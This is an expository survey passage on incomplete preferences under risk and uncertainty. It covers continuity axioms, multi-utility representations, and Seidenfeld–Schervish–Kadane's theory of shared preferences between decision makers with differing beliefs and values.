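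Giarlotta and Watson (2020), in *A bi-preference interplay between transitivity and completeness*, separate the ordering part of the proof from the connectedness part. Suppose x ≻ y, and take the set of all options strictly better than y or strictly worse than x. This set already includes every option indifferent to y, since those are strictly worse than x, and every option indifferent to x, since those are strictly better than y. The set is therefore both open and closed. It contains x, so by connectedness it contains every option.

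Suppose v and w are incomparable. We have just seen that v is either strictly better than y or strictly worse than x. If v ≻ y, the same result applied to v and y implies that w is strictly better than y or strictly worse than v. The second is impossible, so y is strictly worse than both v and w. The set of options strictly worse than both is again the same as the set of options at most as good as both, because if one of the latter were indifferent to v, w would be at least as good as v. So this set is also open and closed, and it contains y. It must then contain v, which is impossible because v is not strictly worse than itself. If v is strictly worse than x instead, the same argument works with "better" and "worse" exchanged.

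The theorem needs at least one strict preference. If someone considers each lottery at least as good as itself and ranks no other pair, their preferences satisfy both continuity conditions but are incomplete.

Changing the notion of convergence doesn't help much. Giarlotta and Watson show that we can let the preferences themselves determine which sets are open and closed, by declaring the strict sets open and the weak sets closed. The options then cannot be connected if the preorder has both a strict preference and a gap. But the set of lotteries is connected under any notion of convergence in which mixtures vary continuously with their weights, so no such notion can make the strict sets open and the weak sets closed for a preorder of this kind.

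With independence, we can state the conflict using mixtures alone. Dubra (2010), in *Continuity and Completeness under Risk*, considers the condition that if p ≻ q, then for any lottery r, some mixture of p and r with positive weight on both is still strictly better than q. This strengthens the Archimedean axiom, which applies only when r is worse than q. When there are finitely many outcomes and at least one strict preference, Dubra proves that any two of mixture continuity, this stronger condition and completeness imply the third. McCarthy and Mikkola extend the result to any number of outcomes. They also found a precedent in a 1962 paper by Aumann, who claimed without proof that the two continuity conditions make comparability transitive.

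### Which condition to give up

McCarthy and Mikkola present their theorem as an impossibility result. Both conditions seem to express the idea that no difference in value is infinitely small compared with another, but together they imply completeness. McCarthy and Mikkola find the conditions about equally plausible in the abstract, and suggest that any case for one over the other must depend on what the preferences are about. They also mention that someone could treat the result as a new argument for completeness, or even against independence.

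The theorem is a weak argument for completeness. It implies that one of the two conditions must fail at the ends of a gap like the patient's, but not that having a gap is irrational. On the weak reading, the open condition fails, even though the patient gives nothing infinite weight.

Truman Bewley's 1986 work on gaps in beliefs assumed that strict preference is open. Evren recounts that most later theorists instead assumed that weak preference is closed, as Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok did in 2004.

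### Starting from open strict preference

Evren's theorem, from a 2012 working paper published in 2014, is the counterpart of theirs for open strict preference. Let the outcomes form a compact metric space, and let ≻ be a transitive relation on lotteries over these outcomes that never ranks a lottery above itself and ranks at least one pair. Then a compact set of continuous utility functions represents ≻ by the strict reading if and only if ≻ satisfies independence and, for every lottery, the set of strictly better lotteries and the set of strictly worse lotteries are both open. With finitely many outcomes, a set of functions is compact when it is closed and bounded.

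Compactness comes from the openness of strict preference. If p ≻ q, we can rescale every utility function so that p is worth 1 and q is worth 0. Because strict preference is open, p remains strictly better than q if we mix a small enough chance of any outcome x into either of them. Suppose a 10% chance is small enough for every x. Mixing it into q gives 0.1u(x) < 1, and mixing it into p gives 0.9 + 0.1u(x) > 0, so every utility lies between −9 and 10. A similar argument limits how much the functions can vary between nearby outcomes.

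The patient's functions behave this way on the strict reading. If M is worth 1 and L(0.2) is worth 0, the value of B ranges from 1.6 to 8. On the weak reading, we could also use M and L(0.3) as the reference pair, and the value of B would then have no upper limit.

Compactness also guarantees that strict preference is open. If every function in a compact set gives p a higher expected utility than q, there is a smallest margin between the two, so every function still ranks p above q after any small enough change to p and q. Without compactness there may be no smallest margin. For example, the functions (0, m, 1) with m strictly between 0.3 and 0.7 all give M a higher expected utility than L(0.3), but the margin, m − 0.3, can be arbitrarily small.

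Strict preference doesn't distinguish indifference from incomparability, since in both cases neither option is strictly better. Evren also proves a theorem for preorders, in which two lotteries are indifferent exactly when all the functions give them equal expected utilities. The theorem requires that indifference satisfy independence, and that p and q be indifferent if lotteries strictly better than q and lotteries strictly worse than q both come arbitrarily close to p. L(0.3) is not indifferent to M under this condition, because lotteries strictly worse than M come arbitrarily close to L(0.3) but lotteries strictly better than M do not.

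### The price of the strict reading

On the strict reading, an option can be better by some utilities and equal by all the rest without being preferred. For the patient, this affects only borderline comparisons, such as M against L(0.3), and no realistic set of questions could locate the border exactly. It matters much more for a board that prefers a plan only when every member strictly favours it. One indifferent member is then enough to leave the plan unranked against the status quo, even if everyone else would gain a great deal.

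Stochastic dominance is another example. The set of all non-constant utility functions that never fall as money increases includes some that are flat between 49 and 50, so on the strict reading a sure payment of 50 is not strictly better than a sure 49. The usual dominance ranking does put 50 strictly above 49, but its strict preferences are not open, because 50 no longer dominates 49 once it is mixed with any positive chance of 0. Evren's theorem therefore excludes the usual ranking, which is one of the oldest and most widely accepted incomplete rankings.

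Evren acknowledges that this is a normative disadvantage, but considers it reasonable if we treat a representation theorem as an analytical tool. With the strict reading, one can find every maximal lottery in a convex menu by maximising the functions in a convex representing set one at a time. That is a good reason for an economist to prefer the strict reading when modelling choices, but it gives the patient no reason to leave M and L(0.3) unranked.

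### Aumann utilities on the weak reading

Gorno's theorem provides a set made up entirely of Aumann utilities while keeping the weak reading. The patient's case shows why mixing a little of one Aumann utility into each function, as Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also do, leaves the preferences unchanged. If (0, 0.5, 1) gets weight 1/n and u1 gets the rest, the mixture gives M the value 0.3 + 0.2/n, which is 0.32 when n is 10 and 0.302 when n is 100. Every mixture gives M a higher value than L(0.3). Each also ranks M above some lotteries that the patient leaves unranked against M, as the mixture with n = 100 does for L(0.301), but for any such lottery a large enough n reverses the ranking. The sequence of mixtures, together with a similar one for u2, therefore represents the patient's preferences.

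McCarthy and colleagues show that a preorder with a multi-utility representation has one made up entirely of Aumann utilities if and only if the preorder has at least one Aumann utility.

But such a set cannot be compact if the preferences are incomplete and include a strict preference. Evren proves this using Schmeidler's theorem. If every function is an Aumann utility, then p ≻ q on the weak reading exactly when every function gives p a strictly higher expected utility. If the set were also compact, strict preference would be open. Weak preference is closed because the functions are continuous, so by Schmeidler's theorem the preferences would have to be complete.

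For the patient, the set of functions with m strictly between 0.3 and 0.7 is not compact because it excludes the functions at m = 0.3 and m = 0.7, and adding them would bring back u1 and u2. Rescaling the functions doesn't make the set compact. Dividing each function by (m − 0.3)(0.7 − m) makes the set closed, but the functions then grow without limit as m approaches either endpoint.

The table compares the three representations, with W fixed at 0 and B at 1.

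| Representation | Values of M in the set | M against L(0.3) | Compact? | All Aumann utilities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubra and colleagues | 0.3 to 0.7, ends included | M strictly better | yes | no |
| Gorno | 0.3 to 0.7, ends excluded | M strictly better | no | yes |
| Evren | 0.3 to 0.7, ends included | incomparable | yes | yes |

### Separating strict preference from weak preference

Schmeidler's theorem assumes that x is strictly better than y exactly when x is at least as good as y and y is not at least as good as x. Tsogbadral Galaabaatar and Edi Karni drop this assumption. Their *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences* (2013) mainly concerns incompleteness in both beliefs and tastes, but they treat lotteries alone in a companion paper. According to Evren, they start there from an open strict preference, represent it by the strict reading, and then define p as weakly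 preferred to q when every lottery strictly better than p is also strictly better than q.

By this definition, the patient weakly prefers M to L(0.3). Any lottery strictly better than M is worth more than 0.3 under u1 and more than 0.7 under u2, so it is also strictly better than L(0.3). The patient does not weakly prefer L(0.3) to M, because L(0.5) is strictly better than L(0.3) but not than M. Yet the patient has no strict preference between M and L(0.3). Karni (2011), in *Continuity, completeness and the definition of weak preferences*, shows that this definition allows gaps while keeping all the continuity properties of complete preferences. The definition also distinguishes gaps from ties, and agrees with the usual one when preferences are complete.

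Evren asks how such a person would choose. If only strict preferences rule options out, the patient may choose either M or L(0.3), as under Evren's own theorem, and the approach has the same drawback. If a one-way weak preference is enough to rule an option out, the patient must choose M, as under the theorem of Dubra and colleagues. The new definition lets both kinds of continuity hold, but it does not settle which relation should guide choice.

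The definition also needs a best and a worst lottery, which Galaabaatar and Karni assume. Suppose the outcomes are an apple, a pear and a biscuit. One utility function values them at 1, 0 and 0.4, and another at 0, 1 and 0.4. No lottery is strictly better than the apple, because none is worth more than 1 under the first function. Likewise, none is strictly better than the pear. The definition therefore makes the apple and the pear indifferent, although each function gives one of them its highest value and the other its lowest.

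Evren repairs the definition by requiring it to hold after we mix any third lottery into both options. Suppose we mix the apple and the pear each with an equal chance of the biscuit. A lottery with a 75% chance of the apple and a 25% chance of the pear is strictly better than the apple mixture, which is worth 0.7 and 0.2 under the two functions, but not strictly better than the pear mixture, which is worth 0.2 and 0.7. The apple is therefore no longer weakly preferred to the pear, and by symmetry the pear is not weakly preferred to the apple.

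### Intervals instead of functions

Manzini and Mariotti (2008), in *On the Representation of Incomplete Preferences over Risky Alternatives*, represent incomplete preferences with an interval of utilities for each lottery instead of a set of utility functions. In an interval order, one option is strictly better than another when its whole interval lies above the other's. If M has the interval from 0.3 to 0.7 and each L(q) has the single value q, this rule gives the patient's strict preferences between M and the lotteries L(q), apart from the borderline cases.

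Differences appear once M is part of both options. Compare M with a coin toss between M and L(0.2). M has higher utility than L(0.2) under both u1 and u2, so it also has higher utility than the toss. But if we average the intervals, the toss gets the interval from 0.25 to 0.45, which overlaps with M's, so the two are unranked. Comparing intervals ignores the fact that M's worth, whatever it is, is the same in both options. Evren points out that independence typically fails in this way in Manzini and Mariotti's representation when the shared part is large.

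Intervals also miss cases where two uncertain values offset each other. A coin toss between the apple and the pear is worth 0.5 under both functions, so it is strictly better than the biscuit, which is worth 0.4, although neither fruit alone is better than the biscuit. But the apple and the pear each have the interval from 0 to 1, so averaging them gives the toss the same interval, which contains 0.4. Under Manzini and Mariotti's axioms, if three lotteries are all incomparable with one another, a coin toss between two of them cannot be strictly better than the third, which rules out the preference for the toss.

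## What happens when beliefs have gaps as well as values?

So far we have known the probabilities in every lottery, which means gaps could come only from values. But people are often unsure of the probabilities too. The members of a board, for example, may disagree about a plan's chances as well as about what success would be worth. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995), in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, allow for both kinds of gap. They wrote for statisticians who want to know whether a conclusion still holds when the assumed probabilities change. These statisticians usually start with a set of probability distributions and a single measure of loss. Seidenfeld and colleagues started with preferences alone and asked what set of beliefs and utilities those preferences imply.

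### Horse lotteries

A horse lottery is an act that yields a lottery with known probabilities, and which lottery it yields can depend on the true state of the world, much as a bet's result depends on which horse wins. Suppose a patient either carries a certain gene (state 1) or does not (state 2), and the outcomes are again W, M and B. A treatment that gives carriers M and non-carriers an even chance of W or B is a horse lottery. To mix two horse lotteries, we mix their results within each state. An ordinary lottery such as L(0.3) is a horse lottery that yields the same lottery in every state.

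Anscombe and Aumann proved the standard theorem for complete preferences over such acts in *A Definition of Subjective Probability* (1963). They added state-independence to von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Under this axiom, someone who prefers one lottery to another in one state, with the results in all other states held fixed, has the same preference in every other state, except states that they treat as impossible. The preferences then determine a unique probability distribution p over states and a utility function u over outcomes that is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. The value of an act is the sum, over all states s, of p(s) times the expected utility of the lottery that the act yields in s. Together p and u form a probability-utility pair, in which an outcome has the same utility in every state.

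### Two doctors with different beliefs and values

Suppose two doctors, Adams and Young, both rank B above M and M above W. On a utility scale with W at 0 and B at 1, Adams gives the gene a probability of 0.1 and values M at 0.1, while Young gives the gene a probability of 0.3 and values M at 0.4. These numbers come from an example by Seidenfeld and colleagues. Which probability-utility pairs respect every strict preference that the two doctors share?

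In *On the Shared Preferences of Two Bayesian Decision Makers* (1989), Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish considered two people who differ in both beliefs and utilities but rank at least one pair of prizes the same way. They showed that the only combinations of a probability and a utility that agree with all the strict preferences the two people share are each person's own.

We can check this for the doctors by multiplying the probability of each state by the utility of each outcome. Each product is what the outcome contributes to an act's value when the patient receives that outcome in that state.

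| | M in state 1 | B in state 1 | M in state 2 | B in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Young | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Half-half mixture | 0.065 | 0.20 | 0.185 | 0.80 |

With W at 0 in both states, any expected utility over acts that respects the shared strict preferences must be a weighted sum of the doctors' rows, with no negative weights. This follows from the same kind of separation argument as the uniqueness theorem. We therefore only need to check which weighted sums are probability-utility pairs. In the half-half mixture, M is worth 0.065/0.20 = 0.325 of B in state 1, but 0.185/0.80, or about 0.231, of B in state 2. A probability-utility pair would give the same ratio in both states, so the mixture is not such a pair and its utility is state-dependent.

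Other weights don't help. In each state, the relative value of M is a weighted average of Adams's 0.1 and Young's 0.4, with each doctor's weight multiplied by the probability that doctor gives the state. Young gives state 1 three times the probability that Adams does, but gives state 2 a lower probability. Young's 0.4 therefore counts for more in state 1 than in state 2, unless one doctor has no weight.

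We could instead average the beliefs and the values separately, which gives the gene a probability of 0.2 and M a value of 0.25. This is a probability-utility pair, but it reverses a preference that the doctors share. Suppose treatment X gives carriers a 90% chance of B and a 10% chance of M, and does nothing for anyone else. Treatment Y does nothing for carriers and gives everyone else M. Adams values X at 0.091 and Y at 0.090, and Young values them at 0.282 and 0.280, so both prefer X. With the averaged beliefs and values, X is worth 0.185 and Y is worth 0.200.

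One might doubt whether this shared preference should bind a compromise, since the doctors hold it for different reasons. Adams thinks carriers are rare, which favours Y, but considers partial relief nearly worthless. Young values partial relief more but also thinks carriers are more common. Adams's beliefs combined with Young's values would favour Y, 0.36 to 0.094. Seidenfeld and colleagues mention that one could keep the set of pairs convex by limiting which shared preferences count, and cite Isaac Levi's work on this. They decline to do so because they want their theory to cover the strict preferences two people share as a special case.

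If every shared preference does count, the set of agreeing pairs consists of two isolated points, so it is neither convex nor connected. The earlier theorems got their sets of utilities from the separating hyperplane theorem, which produces convex sets. Here it would also produce all the mixtures that aren't probability-utility pairs. This difficulty arises only when both beliefs and values differ. If the doctors agreed about the gene, any mixture of their rows would be a pair with the same belief and an averaged utility, and if they agreed about M, it would be a pair with an averaged belief.

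*Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1991) finds that the conditions for a compromise between two people remain very restrictive even when utilities can vary with the state, provided that these state-dependent utilities are identifiable.

### Three axioms for strict preference

Seidenfeld and colleagues take strict preference as basic. They consider finitely many states and a finite or countably infinite set of prizes. Their first axiom is that strict preference is transitive and that no act is strictly better than itself. The second is independence, applied to horse lotteries. The third is a form of continuity. Suppose that acts Gₙ converge to G, acts Hₙ converge to H, and Gₙ ≻ Hₙ for every n. Then anything strictly better than G must also be strictly better than H, and anything strictly worse than H must also be strictly worse than G, but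 the axiom does not require G ≻ H.

This axiom does not determine what happens at the ends of a gap. On the strict reading of unanimity, the original patient's set of values for M can include or exclude the endpoints 0.3 and 0.7, and the preferences satisfy all three axioms either way. Evren's axioms allow only the set that includes both endpoints.

Seidenfeld and colleagues take strict preference as basic, so they have to define indifference. An agent is indifferent between two acts if replacing one with the other in any mixture doesn't change how that mixture compares with any other act.

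Nau assumes a worst and a best outcome, relying on an earlier result that we can always add a worst act W and a best act B without disturbing the original preferences or violating the axioms. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (Zaffalon and Miranda, 2015) develops a similar theory that needs only a worst act. Its continuity axiom is closer to the usual Archimedean one. If a preference lacks a worst act, we can add one with the fewest possible new rankings, but the resulting preference violates this axiom unless the original was empty. Zaffalon and Miranda show that this does not contradict the earlier result, because the two theories use different forms of continuity.

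### Assigning values one act at a time

Seidenfeld and colleagues gradually fill the gaps until the preference is complete, instead of separating a convex set from a point. They take an act H and compare it with each lottery L(x). The values of x for which L(x) is worse than H set a lower limit on H's value, and those for which L(x) is better set an upper limit. They choose a value v in this interval, declare H indifferent to L(v), and add every strict preference that follows.

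Let G be a mixture of H and L(v), and let G′ be the mixture with the two weights swapped. Making H indifferent to L(v) also makes G indifferent to G′. If the existing preference ranks a mixture of X and G above a mixture of Y and G′ with the same weights, we can then cancel G and G′ and conclude that X ≻ Y. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that the enlarged preference still satisfies all three axioms. We can choose any value strictly inside the interval, or an endpoint unless the existing strict preferences exclude it. For example, M ≻ L(0.3) excludes 0.3 as a value for M.

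For the doctors, we start with the act that gives carriers B and everyone else W. Its interval runs from 0.1 to 0.3, the doctors' two probabilities for the gene. The act that gives M only to carriers has an interval from 0.01 to 0.12, and the act that gives M only to non-carriers has one from 0.09 to 0.28. If we assign 0.2 to the first act, these two intervals shrink to the single values 0.065 and 0.185, because the half-half mixture is the only weighted average of the doctors' rows with 0.20 in the second column. The ranking is then complete. Assigning 0.1 instead would have given Adams's ranking, and assigning 0.3 would have given Young's.

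When there are infinitely many prizes, the process assigns a value to each act in a countable list, where each act yields a chosen prize in one state and a fixed prize in the others. These values determine the value of every act with finitely many possible prizes. Trying every available choice of value at every step yields a convex set of expected utilities over acts. For acts with finitely many possible prizes, this set contains exactly the utilities that respect every strict preference, whatever order we take the acts in.

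When acts have infinitely many possible prizes, assigning values to the prizes one at a time can turn a strict preference into a tie. Seidenfeld and colleagues give an example with prizes numbered 1, 2, 3, … and infinitely many utility functions. The jth function gives prize 2j the value 0.5 and every other prize 0.25. One lottery yields prizes 2, 4, 6, … with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, and another yields prizes 1, 3, 5, … with the same probabilities. Every function gives the even-numbered lottery a higher expected utility. But if we assign values one prize at a time, we can choose 0.25 at every step, because there are always later functions that give 0.25 to every prize valued so far. In the limit, every prize is worth 0.25 and the two lotteries tie.

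So the completed ranking never reverses a strict preference, but it can turn one into a tie. If a countable list of preferences implies all the others, we can prevent this by also assigning values to the acts on that list. In the example, we would assign different values to the two lotteries early on, and later choices would have to be consistent with that difference.

### Why preferences do not reveal beliefs

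The three axioms give us utilities over acts but don't determine beliefs about states. In Adams's ranking, B has a value of 0.10 in state 1 and 0.90 in state 2, and we took this to mean that Adams gives the gene a probability of 0.1 and values a cure equally in both states. But someone else could think the patient is equally likely to carry the gene or not, value B at 0.2 for carriers and 1.8 for non-carriers, and value M at 0.02 and 0.18. Multiplying these utilities by 0.5 gives Adams's row. This person would make all of Adams's choices while holding very different beliefs.

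If a complete ranking satisfies the axioms, we can represent it using any probabilities that are positive in the states that matter to the ranking, by adjusting the utilities to fit. Anscombe and Aumann's state-independence axiom guarantees that exactly one of these combinations of probabilities and utilities has a utility that doesn't vary with the state, but the axiom doesn't show that this combination describes what the person believes. Nau calls the attribution of state-independent utilities "ultimately arbitrary and untestable", since a larger stake in a state affects choices in the same way as a higher probability.

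Seidenfeld and colleagues regard the usual choice of a probability paired with a state-independent utility as a convention, and think state-dependent utilities are sometimes plausible. They still ask which pairs with state-independent utilities agree with an incomplete preference, but don't claim that those pairs are the person's actual beliefs and values.

### Preferences that no pair respects

For complete preferences, adding state-independence secures at least one agreeing pair, and we might expect the same for incomplete ones. Seidenfeld and colleagues add it as their fourth axiom, but exempt any state that is "potentially null", meaning that the person has no strict preference between any two acts that differ only in that state. The doctors' shared preferences satisfy this axiom. In each state and overall, both doctors prefer M to L(x) when x is below 0.1 and prefer L(x) to M when x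 is above 0.4. From 0.1 to 0.4, they disagree or at least one is indifferent.

Suppose we add two strict preferences, M ≻ L(0.1) and L(0.4) ≻ M, along with whatever follows from them. Neither addition is unreasonable, because each follows the doctor who has a preference when the other is indifferent. Young prefers M to L(0.1), while Adams is indifferent between them. Adams prefers L(0.4) to M, while Young is indifferent. The enlarged preference still satisfies all four axioms, and neither state is potentially null.

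But no probability-utility pair respects it. Any such pair would also respect the original shared preferences, so it would have to be Adams's or Young's. Adams's pair gives M and L(0.1) the same value, which violates the first addition, and Young's gives M and L(0.4) the same value, which violates the second. The remaining utilities are the mixtures that give both doctors positive weight, and all of them are state-dependent. In the 1989 result, too, no compromise exists if it must follow one person's strict preference whenever the other is indifferent.

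How serious this is depends on what we require of each pair. Under the weak reading of unanimity, Adams's and Young's pairs together still represent the enlarged preference. But no single pair of a belief and a utility function respects all the strict preferences, so the preference has no analogue of an Aumann utility.

### "Almost" state-independent utilities

The fourth axiom does not cover potentially null states, so a utility that respects the preferences could rank prizes there in the opposite order from everywhere else. The fifth axiom prevents this. It compares two acts, defined for lotteries K and L, a state s and a number m. The first act yields L in state s and, in every other state, yields L with probability 1/2ᵐ and W otherwise. The second act is the same with K in place of L. The axiom requires that L is strictly better than K exactly when the first act is strictly better than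 the second for every state s and every m = 1, 2, 3, …. As m grows, the difference between the acts outside state s shrinks to zero, so if L is strictly better than K, no utility that respects the preferences can rank K above L in state s.

The doctors' enlarged preference also satisfies the fifth axiom, so five axioms still don't guarantee an agreeing pair. But they guarantee something close to one, which Seidenfeld and colleagues call an almost state-independent utility. For any finite list of prizes and any positive number ε, however small, there are probabilities and state-dependent utilities that meet two conditions:

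- together they respect every strict preference between acts with finitely many possible prizes;
- there is a set of states with total probability at least 1 − ε within which the utility of each listed prize varies by no more than ε.

For example, if Adams has 99% of the weight in the doctors' mixture, M is worth about 0.109 in state 1 and 0.102 in state 2. With 99.9%, the values are about 0.1009 and 0.1002. We can make the difference between the two states as small as we like, but it disappears only when Adams has all the weight, and Adams's own pair violates one of the added preferences.

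The proof assigns each prize a value close to one end of its interval. For M, the lower end is 0.1, and the axioms imply that M is worth at least 0.1 in every state with positive probability. M's overall value is the probability-weighted average of its values across states. If this average is exactly 0.1, M must be worth 0.1 in every state with positive probability, because a higher value in any of them would raise the average above 0.1. If the average is at most 0.1 + ε², the states in which M is worth more than 0.1 + ε have a total probability of at most ε. This is why the definition sets aside a small set of states. The proof then finds the interval for the next prize and repeats the argument.

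By the same argument, an exact pair exists if there are finitely many prizes between W and B and each prize's interval includes at least one of its ends. The original shared preferences meet this condition, since M can be worth 0.1 or 0.4, but the enlarged preference excludes both values. Seidenfeld and colleagues did not know whether there is always a utility that is almost state-independent for infinitely many prizes at once.

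Even when exact pairs exist, they may not be enough to recover the preferences. Suppose a third doctor, Evans, thinks the patient has a 50% chance of carrying the gene, and values M at 0.1 for carriers and 0.4 for everyone else. The strict preferences that all three doctors share satisfy the five axioms, because M's lowest and highest values are still 0.1 and 0.4, both in each state and overall. Evans values curing only carriers at 0.5, so the shared preferences leave that act unranked against L(0.4). But some algebra shows that no agreeing probability-utility pair gives the gene a probability above 0.3. All the pairs therefore rank L(0.4) higher, and we can't tell from them that the shared preferences leave the two acts unranked.

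Nau describes the result of Seidenfeld and colleagues as one-way agreement. He obtains a two-way representation for finitely many states and prizes by strengthening state-independence.

### Updating on evidence

Seidenfeld and colleagues define preferences given an event by comparing acts that yield the same results whenever the event does not occur. Under the independence axiom, the comparison does not depend on what those shared results are. These conditional preferences satisfy the same axioms as the original preferences.

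We can then update in two ways. We can take each pair of a probability and a utility in the representing set and condition the probability on the event by Bayes' rule. Or we can work out the preferences given the event and represent those directly. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that every updated pair agrees with the conditional preferences. They also prove that every agreeing pair comes from updating some member of the original set, provided that the event is not potentially null and the pair doesn't rely on endpoints that the original strict preferences exclude.

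The condition about null events matters. Suppose someone strictly prefers B to W, but the probabilities in their set for state 1 range from 0.5 to 1 inclusive. One member of the set then gives state 2 zero probability, so on the strict reading the person has no strict preference between any acts that differ only in state 2. Their conditional preferences given state 2 are therefore empty, and even a utility that ranks W above B agrees with them. But no member of the original set yields such a utility, since they all rank B above W.

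A second example shows how updating can tie beliefs to values. Suppose an illness has one of three possible causes, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and let u be the utility of M. Someone's preferences among a few acts imply that

½p₃u < p₁ < p₃u < p₂ < p₃ < u < ½p₃ + ½.

Here p₁ is the value of a treatment that brings a full cure if the first cause is responsible and no relief otherwise. The value of a treatment that brings partial relief if the third cause is responsible, and none otherwise, is p₃u. So p₁ < p₃u means a strict preference for the second treatment.

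These preferences imply that the person must also prefer M to L(0.4), although they never compared the two. The three probabilities add up to 1, and since p₁ is below p₃u and p₂ is below p₃, p₃(2 + u) > 1. But p₃ is also below u, so u(2 + u) > 1. Hence u is above √2 − 1, or about 0.414, and therefore above 0.4.

If a test rules out the third cause, the probability of the first becomes p₁/(p₁ + p₂), which equals p₁/(1 − p₃). Since p₁ < p₃u and p₃ < u, this new probability is less than u²/(1 − u). When u is 0.415, the inequalities restrict it to between about 0.291 and 0.294. When u is 0.5, it can be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.5.

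The set of updated pairs is not convex. It contains a pair with u = 0.415 and a probability of 0.293, and another with u = 0.455 and a probability of 0.379. Their midpoint has u = 0.435 and a probability of 0.336, which is just above the upper limit of about 0.335 at that value of u. The link between belief and value is still substantial. If we recorded only a range of probabilities and a range of utilities, we would admit combinations such as u = 0.415 with a probability of 0.4, which the preferences rule out.

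### Keeping the boundary

Seidenfeld and colleagues don't use a separating hyperplane to find the utilities over acts, even though these utilities form a convex set. One reason is that hyperplane proofs usually settle in advance whether the boundary belongs to the set. For example, one version of Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probability requires strict preference to be open, and theories based on weak preference don't distinguish a set from its closure.

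A bet that pays B if an event E occurs and W otherwise shows what this loses. Suppose one person strictly prefers the bet to L(x) for every x up to and including 0.6, and has no strict preference between the bet and L(x) for higher x. A second person has the same preferences, except for having no strict preference at 0.6 either. Seidenfeld and colleagues obtain all probabilities of E above 0.6 for the first person, and also 0.6 itself for the second. Girón and Ríos (1980) start from weak preference, and continuity makes the bet at least as good as L(0.6) for both people, so their theory does not distinguish between them.

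Whether an agreeing pair exists can depend on such a borderline difference. The doctors' original and enlarged preferences differ only in comparisons where one doctor is indifferent, yet two pairs agree with the original preferences and none with the enlarged ones. The proof that almost state-independent utilities exist also requires knowing which endpoints are available.

Zaffalon and Miranda argue that we can achieve this generality more simply by working with the preference cone instead of a set of expected utilities. If there is a worst outcome, we can drop it and treat the difference between any two acts as a gamble, with a separate gain or loss for each combination of state and remaining outcome. The cone consists of the gambles that the person would accept. A gamble on the cone's boundary is acceptable if the cone includes it, so we don't have to assign values to acts step by step.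 We can also use the cone to update on events of probability zero. Zaffalon and Miranda assume finitely many outcomes but allow any number of states, whereas Seidenfeld and colleagues allow countably many prizes but only finitely many states.

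## When can the gaps be divided between beliefs and values?

Adams and Young disagree about both how likely the gene is and how much partial relief is worth, so the gaps in their shared preferences come from both disagreements. Someone else's gaps might come only from doubt about how likely the gene is, or only from doubt about the value of M. These two people would need different help, because a study of how common the gene is would not fill the gaps of someone who is unsure only about what partial relief is worth.

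### Four shapes

Let p be the probability of the gene and m the value of M, with W at 0 and B at 1. Nau distinguishes four kinds of representing set, which we can illustrate with the doctors' numbers:

- Many probabilities with one utility: p ranges from 0.1 to 0.3, and m is 0.25. This is Truman Bewley's model of Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight.
- One probability with many utilities: p is 0.2, and m ranges from 0.1 to 0.4.
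- Every probability with every utility: p ranges from 0.1 to 0.3, m ranges from 0.1 to 0.4, and the set contains all combinations.
- An arbitrary set of pairs, such as Adams's pair and Young's pair and no others.

In each case, the pairs in the set rank acts by the unanimity formula.

Nau thinks that the third shape lacks a compelling basis in axioms but arises naturally when people assess probabilities and utilities separately, as they often do in practice. Rudloff and Ulus (2020), in *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences*, use it to calculate the prices at which an investor would buy or sell a financial claim. They say that using an arbitrary set of pairs instead would not change their main results.

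### Telling the shapes apart

If an act yields the same lottery in every state, its value doesn't depend on p, so a gap between two such constant acts must come from the utilities. A bet that gives B to carriers and W to everyone else has value p, whatever m is, so a gap between this bet and some L(q) must come from the probabilities.

These two tests do not distinguish the third shape from the fourth. Distinguishing them requires acts whose value depends on both p and m, such as the treatments from the doctors' example. X mostly cures carriers and does nothing for anyone else, and Y gives M to non-carriers only.

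| Representing set | M against L(0.2) | Bet on the gene against L(0.15) | X against Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many probabilities, one utility | M better | incomparable | incomparable |
| One probability, many utilities | incomparable | bet better | incomparable |
| Every combination | incomparable | incomparable | incomparable |
| Adams and Young only | incomparable | incomparable | X better |

A preference for X rules out the set of all combinations, because one of them, Adams's belief with Young's value for M, favours Y. A gap between X and Y would not confirm that set, since many other sets also leave the two unranked. A more informative test uses the act that gives M only to non-carriers, which is worth (1 − p)m. If the set contains every combination, the act's value ranges from 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 to 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If it contains only Adams's and Young's own combinations, the value ranges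 from 0.09 to 0.28.

*Revealed preferences under uncertainty* reports some experimental evidence for the first shape, with gaps due to multiple probabilities for an ambiguous event. Cettolin and Riedl designed the choices so that certain patterns would fit Bewley's model but no model with complete preferences.

### Confining the gaps to one source

The first two tests suggest conditions that exclude one source of gaps. Suppose some set of probability-utility pairs represents a person's preferences. If the person can rank every two constant acts, the gaps come only from beliefs. All the pairs must then have the same utility function (with W at 0 and B at 1), because two different functions would rank some lotteries differently. If the person can instead rank the bet on each event against every L(q), the gaps come only from values. All the pairs must then have the same probabilities, because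 if two pairs gave an event different probabilities, the person could not rank the bet on it against L(q) for any q strictly between them.

*Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) calls the two traits indecisiveness in beliefs and indecisiveness in tastes. It gives axioms for the model with one probability and many utilities. It also shows that, under independence and continuity, preferences satisfy a single partial completeness condition if and only if they fit either this model or Bewley's. Someone who satisfies the condition can therefore be undecided in beliefs or in tastes, but not in both.

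Galaabaatar and Karni allow gaps in both beliefs and values at once and give two sets of axioms for this general model. Their earlier working paper, *Objective and Subjective Expected Utility with Incomplete Preferences*, obtains Bewley's model and the model with complete beliefs as special cases. All these results assume finitely many states. Rudloff and Ulus point out that Galaabaatar and Karni also need finitely many outcomes, whereas Ok and colleagues allow a compact metric space of outcomes.

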